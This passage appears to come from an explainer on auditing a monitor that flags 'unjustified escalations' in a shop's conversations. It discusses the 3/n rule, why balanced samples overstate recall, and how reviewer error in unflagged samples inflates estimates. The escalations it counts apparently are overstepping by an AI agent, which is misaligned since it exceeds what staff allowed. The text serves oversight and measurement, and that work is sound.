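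With 10 missed cases, the sample of 1,000 has about a one in three chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the 3/*n* rule for clean runs would put the upper limit at about 29 missed cases in total.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a balanced sample, with similar numbers of flagged and unflagged runs. This works well for estimating precision but can overstate recall. If staff read 100 conversations of each kind, they should expect to find about 31 real cases among the flagged conversations and probably none among the unflagged. The model would then appear to have found every case, although it missed one in ten. To estimate recall, the shop has to read many more unflagged conversations and scale the result from each group up to that group's full size.

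Human readers also make mistakes, and a mistake in the unflagged sample has a large effect. If staff wrongly counted two of the 1,000 conversations as unjustified escalations, the estimated total would rise by about 19. A second person should therefore check every case found in that sample, without knowing what the first reader decided.
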